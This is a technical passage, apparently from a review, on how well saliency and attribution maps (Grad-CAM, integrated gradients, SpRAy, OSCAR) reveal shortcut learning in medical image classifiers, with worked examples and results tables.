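3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until all the weights are random.
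4. Compare the map from each stage with the original.

For Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, this took 17 stages. The team also scrambled single layers while leaving the others intact.

In the second check, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It can do this only by memorising, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers then compare its maps with the properly trained network's maps of the same test images. Both checks compare two maps of one image, whereas the untrained and shuffled baselines described earlier measure agreement between maps of different patients.

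Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant of input gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the team scrambled the model's weights, and they still put positive values on most of a handwritten digit when the model had been trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

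Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. In a map of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of scrambling, because the multiplication lets the picture show through. But the signs of the values had become random, and the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost at once. A person looking at the map would probably not have noticed these changes. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation closely resembles this method in many networks, so a recognisable brain in a relevance map of an MRI scan is not evidence that the map reflects what the network learned.

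Researchers still use these checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight check to a new type of classifier. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) points out that the outcome varies with how researchers choose the random weights.

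Whether a method passes the weight check also depends on the pass mark. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* reports the check for eight methods on two chest X-ray datasets, one for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. A method passed if scrambling the model's weights made an image's map less similar to the original than the maps of two randomly chosen images were to each other. Three methods passed on the pneumothorax images and six on the pneumonia images. Guided backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed in 2018. A method that gives every patient a similar map passes this version more easily, because the pass mark rises with the similarity between different images' maps.

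Grad-CAM passed the 2018 checks but still highlighted the part of the image that could not affect VGG16's output, so passing them is only a minimum requirement.

### Comparing maps with radiologists and with each other

Another test is whether maps highlight the abnormalities that radiologists have outlined. In a benchmark based on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 668 test images from 500 patients. Three other radiologists marked the same findings to provide a human standard. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven mapping methods tested.

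Even so, Grad-CAM's overlap with the outlines was on average 24% lower than the human standard, and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29% less often. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower. Small findings and those with complicated shapes were hardest to locate, partly because the method enlarges a 14×14 grid to an image about 2,000 pixels wide. Grad-CAM also often merged separate patches of disease into one large area. On consolidation, however, its overlap was more than twice that of the human standard.

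Tubes, pacemakers and other devices often act as shortcuts, so the result for them is the most relevant here. The networks detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map fell on a device in only 36% of cases. Either the networks partly inferred the devices from other signs that a patient was very ill, or the maps missed the object that the networks were using. The benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations, because either the network or the mapping method could cause a badly placed map.

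Maps can also look accurate without depending on the image. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* includes a baseline that uses one fixed map, made by averaging the radiologists' outlines (or boxes, for pneumonia) from the training and validation images. The table shows how well this map matched the abnormal pixels in new patients' images, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

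| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the radiologists' outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of the eight methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI was significantly better than the fixed map. If a disease usually appears in one place, a method that always highlights that place will often be right, and its maps will agree perfectly with each other.

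The retraining scores given earlier for XRAI and SmoothGrad came from the study's pneumonia images. On the pneumothorax images, XRAI scored only 0.643 and SmoothGrad 0.176, while two networks trained directly to outline the disease agreed with each other at 0.976. Changing the network design lowered XRAI's score from 0.836 to 0.754 for pneumonia and from 0.643 to 0.487 for pneumothorax. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps across two network designs, and SmoothGrad gave some of the least similar.

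High repeatability is not always a good sign. XRAI was the most repeatable method but failed the weight check on both datasets, so part of its consistency came from something other than what the networks had learned.

### Does heat on a marker mean that the model uses it?

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that layer-wise relevance propagation had highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class than in the other, and the result became a well-known example of a map exposing a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the watermark would have attracted heat anyway. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, added a translucent grey logo with text to some of them, and trained networks in three settings:

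- confounded, with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- balanced, with the watermark on half of each
- absent, with no watermarks

They then tested every network on new images from all three settings. The table gives the average AUC.

| Training setting | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
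| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks from the confounded setting had a sharply lower AUC when the watermark no longer indicated the class, so they clearly relied on it. The networks from the balanced setting did about equally well on all three sets.

If the maps reflected this difference, they should have shown much more heat on the watermark in the confounded setting than in the balanced one. Clark and colleagues divided the average heat in the watermarked area by the average heat in the whole image. For all five mapping methods, the ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whatever the training setting. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network was trained in the confounded or the balanced setting explained only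 2–3%. The maps showed the most heat on the watermark for networks that had never seen one in training.

Much of the heat seems to have come from brightness. The team repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. This changes the pixel values but not how the image looks, and the networks performed about as well as before. Yet several methods, including integrated gradients and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, now generally gave the watermarked area less heat than the same area without a watermark. Another version of layer-wise relevance propagation and Deconvolution, an older gradient-based method, still gave it more, probably because they respond more to edges.

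A second experiment, on 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, changed the lightness of the whole image, as the gain setting does in ultrasound. In the confounded setting, the team darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained this way had an AUC of 0.968 on images altered in the same way but only 0.643 when lightness was unrelated to the class, so they relied heavily on lightness. The maps again barely showed this reliance. With every method except Deconvolution, the share of heat on lightness rose in brighter images and fell in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

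These results warrant caution. The team used photographs and one type of network, kept each method's default settings, and did not test Grad-CAM. It also took the absolute value of the heat, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class. Heat on the watermark in networks trained without it is not clearly a mistake, because the unfamiliar object may have disturbed their predictions, and their AUC was somewhat lower on images with watermarks. The comparison between the confounded and balanced settings is more convincing because both sets of networks had seen the watermark equally often, but only one set depended on it.

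A heatmap may highlight a text marker only because the marker is bright and sharp. The highlighting is a good reason to test whether the model uses the marker, but weak evidence that it does.

Averaging maps doesn't solve this problem and can make it look like a difference between classes. Suppose the ratio is always 2 with a marker and 1 without, as in the watermark experiment, and the marker appears in 80% of images with the disease and 20% of the others. The average ratio is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 in the disease class and 1.2 in the other class. The group-level maps would suggest a shortcut even if the model ignored the marker. They would correctly show that the dataset contains a possible shortcut, but they wouldn't show that the model had learned it.

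### Can maps reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Critics of attribution maps argue that they fail when the shortcut is unknown or spread across the image. Defenders reply that maps find visible shortcuts that sit in a definite place and give researchers ideas to test. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence for both views. The team planted three kinds of shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. A network counted as relying on a shortcut if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the class linked to that shortcut more than 85% of the time. Comparison networks had to do this less than 10% of the time.

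The hand X-ray task was to recognise the stage of bone development, and the tag appeared on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The table shows how similar the maps of tagged images were to an ideal map with heat only on the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Network | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
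| Does not rely on the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row supports the defenders, since the maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But the second row shows that they highlighted it only somewhat less when it didn't rely on the tag, which agrees with the later watermark experiment. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. This supports the critics' view of shortcuts without sharp boundaries.

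Adebayo and colleagues used images without the tag to represent a shortcut that nobody suspects. On the hand X-rays, the similarity scores between the maps of the two kinds of network ranged from 0.35 to 0.75. They conclude that a user would have no clear warning of the shortcut. The scores are hard to interpret on their own, because a low score means that the maps differ, and maps can differ just as much when the same network is trained twice.

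In one experiment, two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The median with maps was still 3 when participants were told about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Only a method that measures the influence of a named concept, such as "tag", lowered the median to 2, and only for participants who had been told what to look for. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than these participants did with dogs.

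Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when the shortcut was missing from the images, the classifier was right 84–90% of the time for the class that usually had it.

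They also criticised the similarity scores in the earlier study. In one of their tests, maps of pure random noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known shortcut, while ideal maps scored 1. This is a fair objection to the scores, but it doesn't affect the experiment with people. Their own result has a practical limit, because the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers already knew to have or lack a particular shortcut. A hospital checking one model for an unknown shortcut has no such collection.

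Defenders can also cite cases where maps raised a useful suspicion. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2024) describes a chest X-ray model, RayDINO, that correctly predicted a fracture, but its map highlighted the patient's neck brace instead of the broken collarbone. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate braces with fractures. This is plausible, but removing the brace from the image would test the explanation better than the map does. The COVID-19 X-ray audit, which *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cites as an example of what these methods can reveal, is more convincing because its researchers edited the markers and saw the predictions change.

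The evidence supports using attribution maps to find possible shortcuts to test, especially small, visible objects such as text and tubes. However, a model may still use shortcuts even if its maps highlight nothing suspicious. A false alarm leads to an extra experiment, but a shortcut that the maps miss may stay in the model when a hospital starts to use it.

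## Grouping maps and comparing them with maps for acquisition variables

An average map can hide that a model uses different evidence for different patients. Suppose a lung ultrasound classifier relies on the pleura and the B-lines in half of the patients with COVID-19, and on a logo and a depth scale in the other half. Each attribution map has a value of 0.5 in the two regions the model uses and 0 in the other two. The mean map is then 0.25 in all four regions, and the variance map is about 0.06. A second model would produce the same mean and variance maps if half of its attribution maps highlighted the pleura and the logo, and the other half the B-lines and the depth scale. To tell the two models apart, researchers need to know which regions are highlighted together and in which patients.

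In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) show that averaging heatmaps can hide the features a network uses. Their network recognised ships by the wheelhouse in some photographs and by the sails or the bow in others, but the average heatmap mainly highlighted the centre of the image. They therefore developed a method that sorts heatmaps into groups.

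### Spectral Relevance Analysis

The method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, works as follows:

1. Make an attribution map of every image for the class in question. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, so that there are fewer values to compare.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point and the link between two maps has a weight that shows how alike they are.
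4. Calculate the graph's eigenvectors, which give each map a short list of coordinates.
5. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which suggests how many groups there are.
6. Cluster the maps by their coordinates and look at examples from each group.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the mathematics. A common choice for the similarity of maps h_i and h_j is

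s_ij = exp( −‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ² )

where ‖h_i − h_j‖ is the distance between the maps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Researchers often keep only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours. If S is the table of all similarities and D contains each map's total similarity to the others on its diagonal, the graph Laplacian is

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of L is a set of values, one for each map, that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, maps with strong links between them have similar values.

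Four maps are enough to see this. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.8, as do C and D, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. Leaving out each map's similarity to itself, the totals are all 1, so L is simply I − S. Its eigenvalues and eigenvectors are:

| Eigenvalue | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.8 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

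The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two groups. The signs in the second row show that A is grouped with B, and C with D. If all six pairs had a similarity of 1/3 instead, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, and the largest gap would come after the first, which suggests a single group.

The maps can also be computed at deeper layers instead of in pixel space. Delzer and Bender point out that attribution values from these layers can separate features that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture. This might help with gain or speckle in ultrasound, which cover the same pixels as the anatomy. However, maps from deep layers are hard to read, so someone would still have to look at the images to work out what the members of a group have in common.

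### What the groups revealed, and where they failed

Lapuschkin and colleagues first applied SpRAy to the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older method that is not a neural network. SpRAy separated four groups of maps, which highlighted:

- the horse and rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
- a source tag in wide photographs
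- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

The tag is the photographer's watermark mentioned earlier, and about a fifth of the horse photographs had it. Cutting it out greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence that the model relied on the tag than the groups are. SpRAy also split this one shortcut into two groups, because the tag's position depended on the shape of the photograph. For the same reason, if a model relied on a text marker placed in a random corner, SpRAy would probably divide its maps into four groups. A researcher could see the marker in each group, whereas the mean map would show nothing.

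Researchers already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, so the result for aeroplanes is more impressive. The team also trained a neural network on the PASCAL images, and the eigenvalue gaps for "aeroplane" were large. One group of maps highlighted the borders, where software had padded the photographs to make them square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Researchers had earlier checked the heatmaps for all 20 classes manually and missed this shortcut. Medical images often need padding too, so networks trained on them could learn the same kind of shortcut.

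Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on a harder task, labelling every image by whether the shortcut is present. Many methods for correcting a model need these labels. The researchers ran such methods on small synthetic and real datasets with a very strong link between shortcut and class, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with groups of very unequal size. Unequal group sizes matter because the rare images, such as those of patients with the disease but without the shortcut, are often the ones that expose it. Labelling these few images correctly is much harder than finding that a large group of maps highlights a tag.

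The 2026 finding therefore suggests that failing to find a suspicious group is weak evidence that there isn't one, but it doesn't undermine the original discoveries. A person also has to interpret the groups that SpRAy finds. In ultrasound, two groups of maps might differ because patients have different signs of disease or because the hospital used two probes. If the metadata include the probe, researchers can check whether the groups match the probes.

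### Adding a model for the suspect variable

In the 2025 study that introduced OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations), Achara and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the suspect variable and check whether its maps resemble those of the diagnostic model. Nobody has to recognise the shortcut in the image, which is useful for variables such as sex, whose visible signs in a brain scan are unclear even to clinicians.

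The method needs three models:

- the audited model, which predicts the diagnosis and may have learned a shortcut
- a model of the suspect variable, trained on the same images as the reference but with that variable as the label
- a reference model, which predicts the diagnosis but was trained on data in which the suspect variable and the diagnosis are unrelated, or nearly so

All three models produce an attribution map for every test image. OSCAR divides the image into regions, which can be grid squares, patches that follow the edges in the image, or parts from an anatomical atlas. It averages the heat within each region of a map and ranks the regions, with 1 for the hottest. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one profile per model.

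The reference is needed because two models can have similar profiles for reasons other than a shortcut, such as shared anatomy or the mapping method. Heat that the reference shares with both models, such as the hot edge of the brain that Tinauer and colleagues found after skull-stripping, should largely drop out of the comparison.

OSCAR removes the shared part with a partial correlation. It fits a straight line that predicts the audited model's profile from the reference's and keeps the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. It does the same for the suspect variable's model. If e_r is the audited model's residual in region r and v_r is the other model's, the partial correlation is

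ρ = Σ e_r · v_r / √( Σ e_r² · Σ v_r² )

In the invented example below, the suspect variable is the scanner. The audited model uses the pleura most and the on-screen text second most, but the text ranks last in the reference.

| Region | Audited rank | Scanner model's rank | Reference rank | Audited residual | Scanner residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on screen | 2 | 1 | 5 | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0.64 |
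| Chest wall | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Pleura | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.84 |
| Lung below the pleura | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
| Bottom edge | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.36 |

The audited profile correlates at 0.3 with the reference, so its predicted rank for the text is 3 + 0.3 × (5 − 3) = 3.6. The actual rank is 2, which leaves a residual of −1.6. The scanner profile's residuals are calculated the same way, using its correlation of −0.8 with the reference. The products of the paired residuals add up to 4.4, and the squared residuals add up to 9.1 for the audited profile and 3.6 for the scanner profile, so the partial correlation is 4.4 / √(9.1 × 3.6) = 0.77. The ordinary correlation between the two profiles is only 0.2. It greatly understates their resemblance because the audited model also ranks the pleura high, as the reference does, and the scanner model does not.

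The adjustment can also lower a correlation. Suppose the audited and scanner profiles correlated at 0.7 with each other and each at 0.8 with the reference, because all three models mainly used the same anatomy. The partial correlation would be (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.17. A real comparison would need many more than five regions, since chance can easily produce a partial correlation of 0.77 with so few.

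OSCAR also maps each region's contribution to the correlation, based on the products in the last column. In the example, these contributions are misleading because a region can contribute a lot even though neither model uses it much. The text is the most obvious candidate for a shortcut, but it contributes less than the pleura. Two-thirds of the total comes from the lung and the bottom edge, which both models rank lower than expected from the reference.

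### Chest X-rays with a planted link to sex

To test OSCAR on medical images, Achara and colleagues trained models to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays from CheXpert and treated the patient's sex as the suspect variable. Sex describes the patient rather than how the image was made, but the method would be the same for a hospital or scanner. They built the training sets so that sex was a useful predictor of effusion for the audited model.

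| Training images | Audited model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Women without effusion | 25 | 2,500 |
| Men without effusion | 4,975 | 2,500 |
| Women with effusion | 4,975 | 2,500 |
| Men with effusion | 25 | 2,500 |

They then tested the models on images in which sex and effusion were unrelated. The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, depending on how they divided the image, and between 0.76 and 0.80 for Inception v3. In the hardest of the four patient groups, the audited ResNet50 classified only about 26% of the images correctly, which is far worse than guessing and confirms that it relied heavily on sex.

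The high values are less surprising given that 99.5% of the training images followed the rule "women have effusion, men do not", which gave the audited model nearly the same task as the model trained to predict sex. The result shows that OSCAR can detect an extreme shortcut, but real datasets rarely have such a strong link between diagnosis and sex.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers gradually raised the share of training images that broke the rule from 0.5% to 40%. The partial correlation fell towards zero, while accuracy in the worst group rose. The ordinary correlation between the audited and sex models barely changed for the X-rays, so it would not have shown that the shortcut was disappearing.

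The results were also stable when the team retrained all three models from different starting points, up to 100 times. A single patient's map can change a lot after retraining, but averaging over regions and taking the median over many images seem to remove much of that variation.

### Encoding barely changed

Achara and colleagues also used a linear probe on the features just before the final layer to measure how strongly the X-ray models encoded sex. For ResNet50, the probe's AUC was 0.924 with the most skewed training set and 0.909 with the balanced one. The two models encoded sex almost equally well, although one relied on it heavily and the other much less. This agrees with Brown and colleagues' finding for age.

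The difference was larger for Inception v3, where the AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.758. Encoding can therefore change along with reliance, but an auditor could not judge reliance from a single probe result. For example, a balanced model with an AUC of 0.909 encodes sex more clearly than a heavily biased one with an AUC of 0.877.

The researchers then tried to remove the information by deleting the direction in the features that the probe used to predict sex, but this had almost no effect on the predictions. They suggest that the models do not carry the relevant information in only one direction. This is a problem for any audit that looks for a shortcut along a single direction.

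### One place or many

For photographs of faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, which the audited model's training data linked to women in the same 99.5% of cases. The lower face contributed most to the partial correlation, which makes sense for a model that uses gender instead of hair. In the X-rays, by contrast, the contributions were spread over much of the image. The shadow of breast tissue might explain this, but Achara and colleagues warn that the model does not necessarily use the features a person would expect.

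They tested the maps without retraining the model, by making regions that aligned with the suspect variable count less toward the prediction and regions that aligned with the reference count more. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

| Images and network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| Faces, Inception v3 | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
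| X-rays, Inception v3 | 34.6% | 33.4% |

The improvement on faces is large, and maps with the same values moved to other places did much worse on average, which is good evidence that the regions mattered. But the method hardly helped with the X-rays, where effusion and the signs of sex can occupy the same regions. Giving less weight to part of an image cannot separate features that overlap.

### Groups of shortcut maps

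OSCAR summarises a whole dataset in one profile per model, so it too can hide several strategies. The extension published in August 2026, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, keeps the ranks for each image separate. It calculates two partial correlations per image:

- shortcut alignment, which compares the audited model with the model of the suspect variable after removing what the reference explains
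- task alignment, which compares the audited model with the reference after removing what the model of the suspect variable explains

A map for each correlation shows the regions that contribute positively to it. The researchers join each image's two maps into one list of numbers and look for recurring patterns, which they call shortcut groups.

They compare two ways of grouping. K-means puts every image in exactly one group, the one whose average is closest. Non-negative matrix factorisation treats each image as a mixture of patterns. It approximates the table V, which has one row per image, as

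V ≈ W · H

where each row of H is a pattern, each row of W gives the amounts of the patterns in one image, and no value is negative. If one pattern is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and another is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), an image with the values (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) is 0.8 of the first plus 0.2 of the second. K-means would simply assign it to a group. The mixture seems more realistic for a model that uses several cues in the same patient.

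In two of the five datasets, the suspect variable concerned how or where an image was made. Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph node tissue from five medical centres, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread there. The suspect variable was the centre, with the five centres combined into two sets. ISIC2019 contains photographs of skin lesions, and the task is to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The suspect variable was which of two source collections a photograph came from. As in the earlier study, the team deliberately skewed the training data to link the suspect variable to the class. The link held for about 97% of the tissue patches and 80% of the skin photographs. In CheXpert, which they used again with sex as the suspect variable, it now held for 90%.

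With eight groups per dataset, the chest X-ray patterns are the easiest to interpret. The shortcut maps highlight the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, and the task maps highlight the lungs. In the tissue patches, both kinds of map are generally spread out, as one would expect if the centres differ in staining or scanner. Achara and colleagues chose to use eight groups and do not claim that a model has eight shortcuts.

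### Can the groups find errors?

If the groups capture real differences in what the model does, some groups should have higher error rates than others. To test this, Achara and colleagues divided the test images into two halves. They formed the groups and measured their error rates on one half, then used these rates to rank the images in the other half by risk. They then calculated what share of the errors in that second half were among its riskiest 20% of images. A random 20% would contain about 20% of the errors.

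They also ranked images by each alignment score alone. The table shows the percentage of errors they found with each ranking for ResNet50 and for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The groups come from matrix factorisation, which nearly always did better than K-means.

| Dataset and network | Shortcut groups | Low task alignment | High shortcut alignment |
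|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 40.2 | 43.0 | 25.1 |
| Chest X-rays, transformer | 57.1 | 60.8 | 27.8 |
| Tissue patches, ResNet50 | 46.2 | 53.6 | 19.7 |
| Tissue patches, transformer | 43.4 | 55.3 | 17.1 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 31.5 | 34.5 | 18.8 |
| Skin lesions, transformer | 40.2 | 44.2 | 20.7 |

The groups beat random choice in every case, so they could help an auditor decide which images to look at. But choosing images by low task alignment did better in all six rows, and it doesn't need groups or known errors. Choosing by high shortcut alignment was no better than chance for the tissue patches and skin lesions. Errors were more common among images where the audited model's map did not resemble the reference's map than among images where it resembled the centre or source model's map.

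Part of this may be because the team made each map explain the class that its own model predicted. If the audited model wrongly predicts "melanoma" and the reference correctly predicts "mole", their maps explain different classes and are likely to differ for that reason alone. An auditor who has a reference model could also just look at the images on which the two models disagree.

The choice of images was not very repeatable either. When the researchers trained new sets of models, only 26–53% of the images in the riskiest fifth stayed the same. The groups are therefore more useful for finding kinds of images to check than for judging a particular patient's result.

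### Covering the shortcut regions

If a model depends on the highlighted shortcut regions, covering them should make its accuracy more even across groups. Achara and colleagues tested this by covering 32 of the 256 squares in a 16×16 grid. They chose the squares with the highest shortcut contributions, those with the highest task contributions, or random squares outside the main shortcut regions. They then measured the accuracy gap, which is the highest accuracy for any group of patients or images minus the lowest. The table shows the change in this gap, in percentage points, when they chose the squares from the maps of the shortcut groups. Negative numbers mean the gap shrank.

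| Dataset and network | Shortcut regions covered | Task regions covered | Random regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| Chest X-rays, transformer | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Tissue patches, ResNet50 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
| Tissue patches, transformer | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |
| Skin lesions, transformer | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

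Covering the shortcut regions had weak and inconsistent effects. The gap shrank in both X-ray models, but for ResNet50 it shrank almost as much when the team covered random squares. It grew in the tissue patches, even though those models were trained on data with a strong link between centre and diagnosis. Covering task regions usually did more harm, which suggests that the task maps identify evidence the models depend on.

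For the tissue patches, the most likely explanation is that the shortcut is spread across the whole patch. Staining and scanner colours affect all of it, so covering an eighth removes some of the evidence of cancer but leaves plenty of evidence about which medical centre the patch came from. Covering squares also produces an image unlike anything in the training data, which alone can change the prediction. With a finer grid, covering random squares lowered the accuracy of ResNet50 on tissue patches by about 24 percentage points.

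To avoid altering the image, the researchers also scaled features inside the models, weakening those in shortcut regions and strengthening those in task regions. With the shortcut groups' maps, this narrowed the X-ray transformer's gap of 36.9 points by 12.8, but ResNet50's by only 0.1. The gap narrowed by 3.1 to 3.5 points for the tissue patches and by 1.0 to 7.4 for the skin lesions. Weakening the shortcut features alone had little effect on the gap for the tissue patches or skin lesions, and sometimes widened it slightly. Most of the benefit there seems to have come from better use of the disease evidence, and the models probably still used the centre or source.

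### Assumptions behind the comparison

Both versions of the method need a record of the suspect variable for each training image. Many ultrasound datasets do not record gain, focus or probe angle, so nobody could train a model to predict them. The two studies also test one variable at a time. Hospitals often differ in machines, software and patients at once, so a high correlation with the maps of a model trained to predict the hospital would not show which difference the audited model used.

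Researchers also need enough images of every combination to train the reference. Achara and colleagues had only 1,374 blond men for a group that should have had 2,500, and could not fully balance the brain scans in their Alzheimer's experiment. Researchers could not have built a balanced set from the early COVID-19 X-ray datasets with a separate source for each class, so the method is unavailable in the datasets where the risk of a shortcut is greatest.

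Even a balanced reference model may still use the shortcut. Achara and colleagues acknowledge this and call the reference approximate. If it used the shortcut as much as the audited model did, the two profiles would be nearly the same and the residuals would be mostly noise. For the tissue patches, the balanced ResNet50 still had an accuracy gap of 28 points, compared with 40 for the audited model. Some centres' patches may be harder to classify, but it is hard to be confident that this model's profile reflects unbiased evidence.

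The choice of reference also affected the results in the 2026 study. When the team retrained only the reference, the share of errors found fell from 54% to 38% for the ResNet50 groups on tissue patches, and from 59% to 47% for the X-ray transformer. Retraining only the model of the suspect variable did not lower either figure noticeably. In some other cases a new reference made little difference or even helped, so it seems sensible to train several references and report the range.

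The original version of OSCAR also needs aligned images, which is a problem for ultrasound because a logo stays in the same region while the pleura moves. The median ranks would therefore preserve the logo but blur the pleura. Calculating the scores separately for each image avoids this, since the three maps being compared show the same picture. Alignment matters again when researchers group or average the results.

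Finally, OSCAR's significance test treats the regions as more independent than they are. It shuffles the region labels 10,000 times and checks how often the shuffled correlation is as strong as the real one. Neighbouring regions usually have similar ranks because attribution maps are smooth, and shuffling destroys this pattern. For example, dividing a 49-cell Grad-CAM map into 256 regions adds no information. Chance correlations would usually fall between −0.12 and 0.12 for 256 unrelated regions, compared with about −0.28 to 0.28 for 49.

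This hardly matters for correlations of 0.90, but a correlation of 0.2 could look significant when it isn't. Achara and colleagues also resampled the test images to calculate confidence intervals, which show how much the result depends on the choice of patients. The intervals don't account for the smoothness of the maps, because it is present in every resample. Sliding a whole profile across the grid instead of shuffling its regions would keep most neighbours together and give a fairer estimate of the correlations that chance can produce.

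## Tests that change the image

To test whether a model relies on a region that an attribution map highlights, researchers can change only that region and see whether the prediction changes. The COVID-19 X-ray audit did this by swapping markers between patients. A similar test covered the regions that OSCAR picked out, but its mixed results show that such changes can be hard to interpret.

Any change to an image can affect a model's output, so the test needs a comparison. Suppose a lung ultrasound classifier gives a patient a 90% probability of COVID-19. Covering the pleura lowers this to 55%, while covering a strip of the same size elsewhere lowers it to 80%. About 10 of the 35 points lost probably come from covering any part of the image, and the other 25 are evidence that the model uses the pleura. A real test would average this difference over many patients and several random strips.

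Researchers should look at the predictions as well as the AUC. If changing the images lowers every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking of patients stays the same and so does the AUC, but fewer patients reach the threshold for a positive result.

Altered images can be used to test a model trained on ordinary images, and changes in its predictions show what it relies on. Training a new model on the altered images instead shows what information they still contain, whether or not the original model used it.

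### Four interventions

| Change to the image | What stays the same | If predictions or accuracy change a lot | If they hardly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the disease region | Everything around it | The model probably needs that region | The model can get its answer from elsewhere |
| Keep only the disease region | The region itself | The model uses the surroundings, or the cut-out image confuses it | The region is enough |
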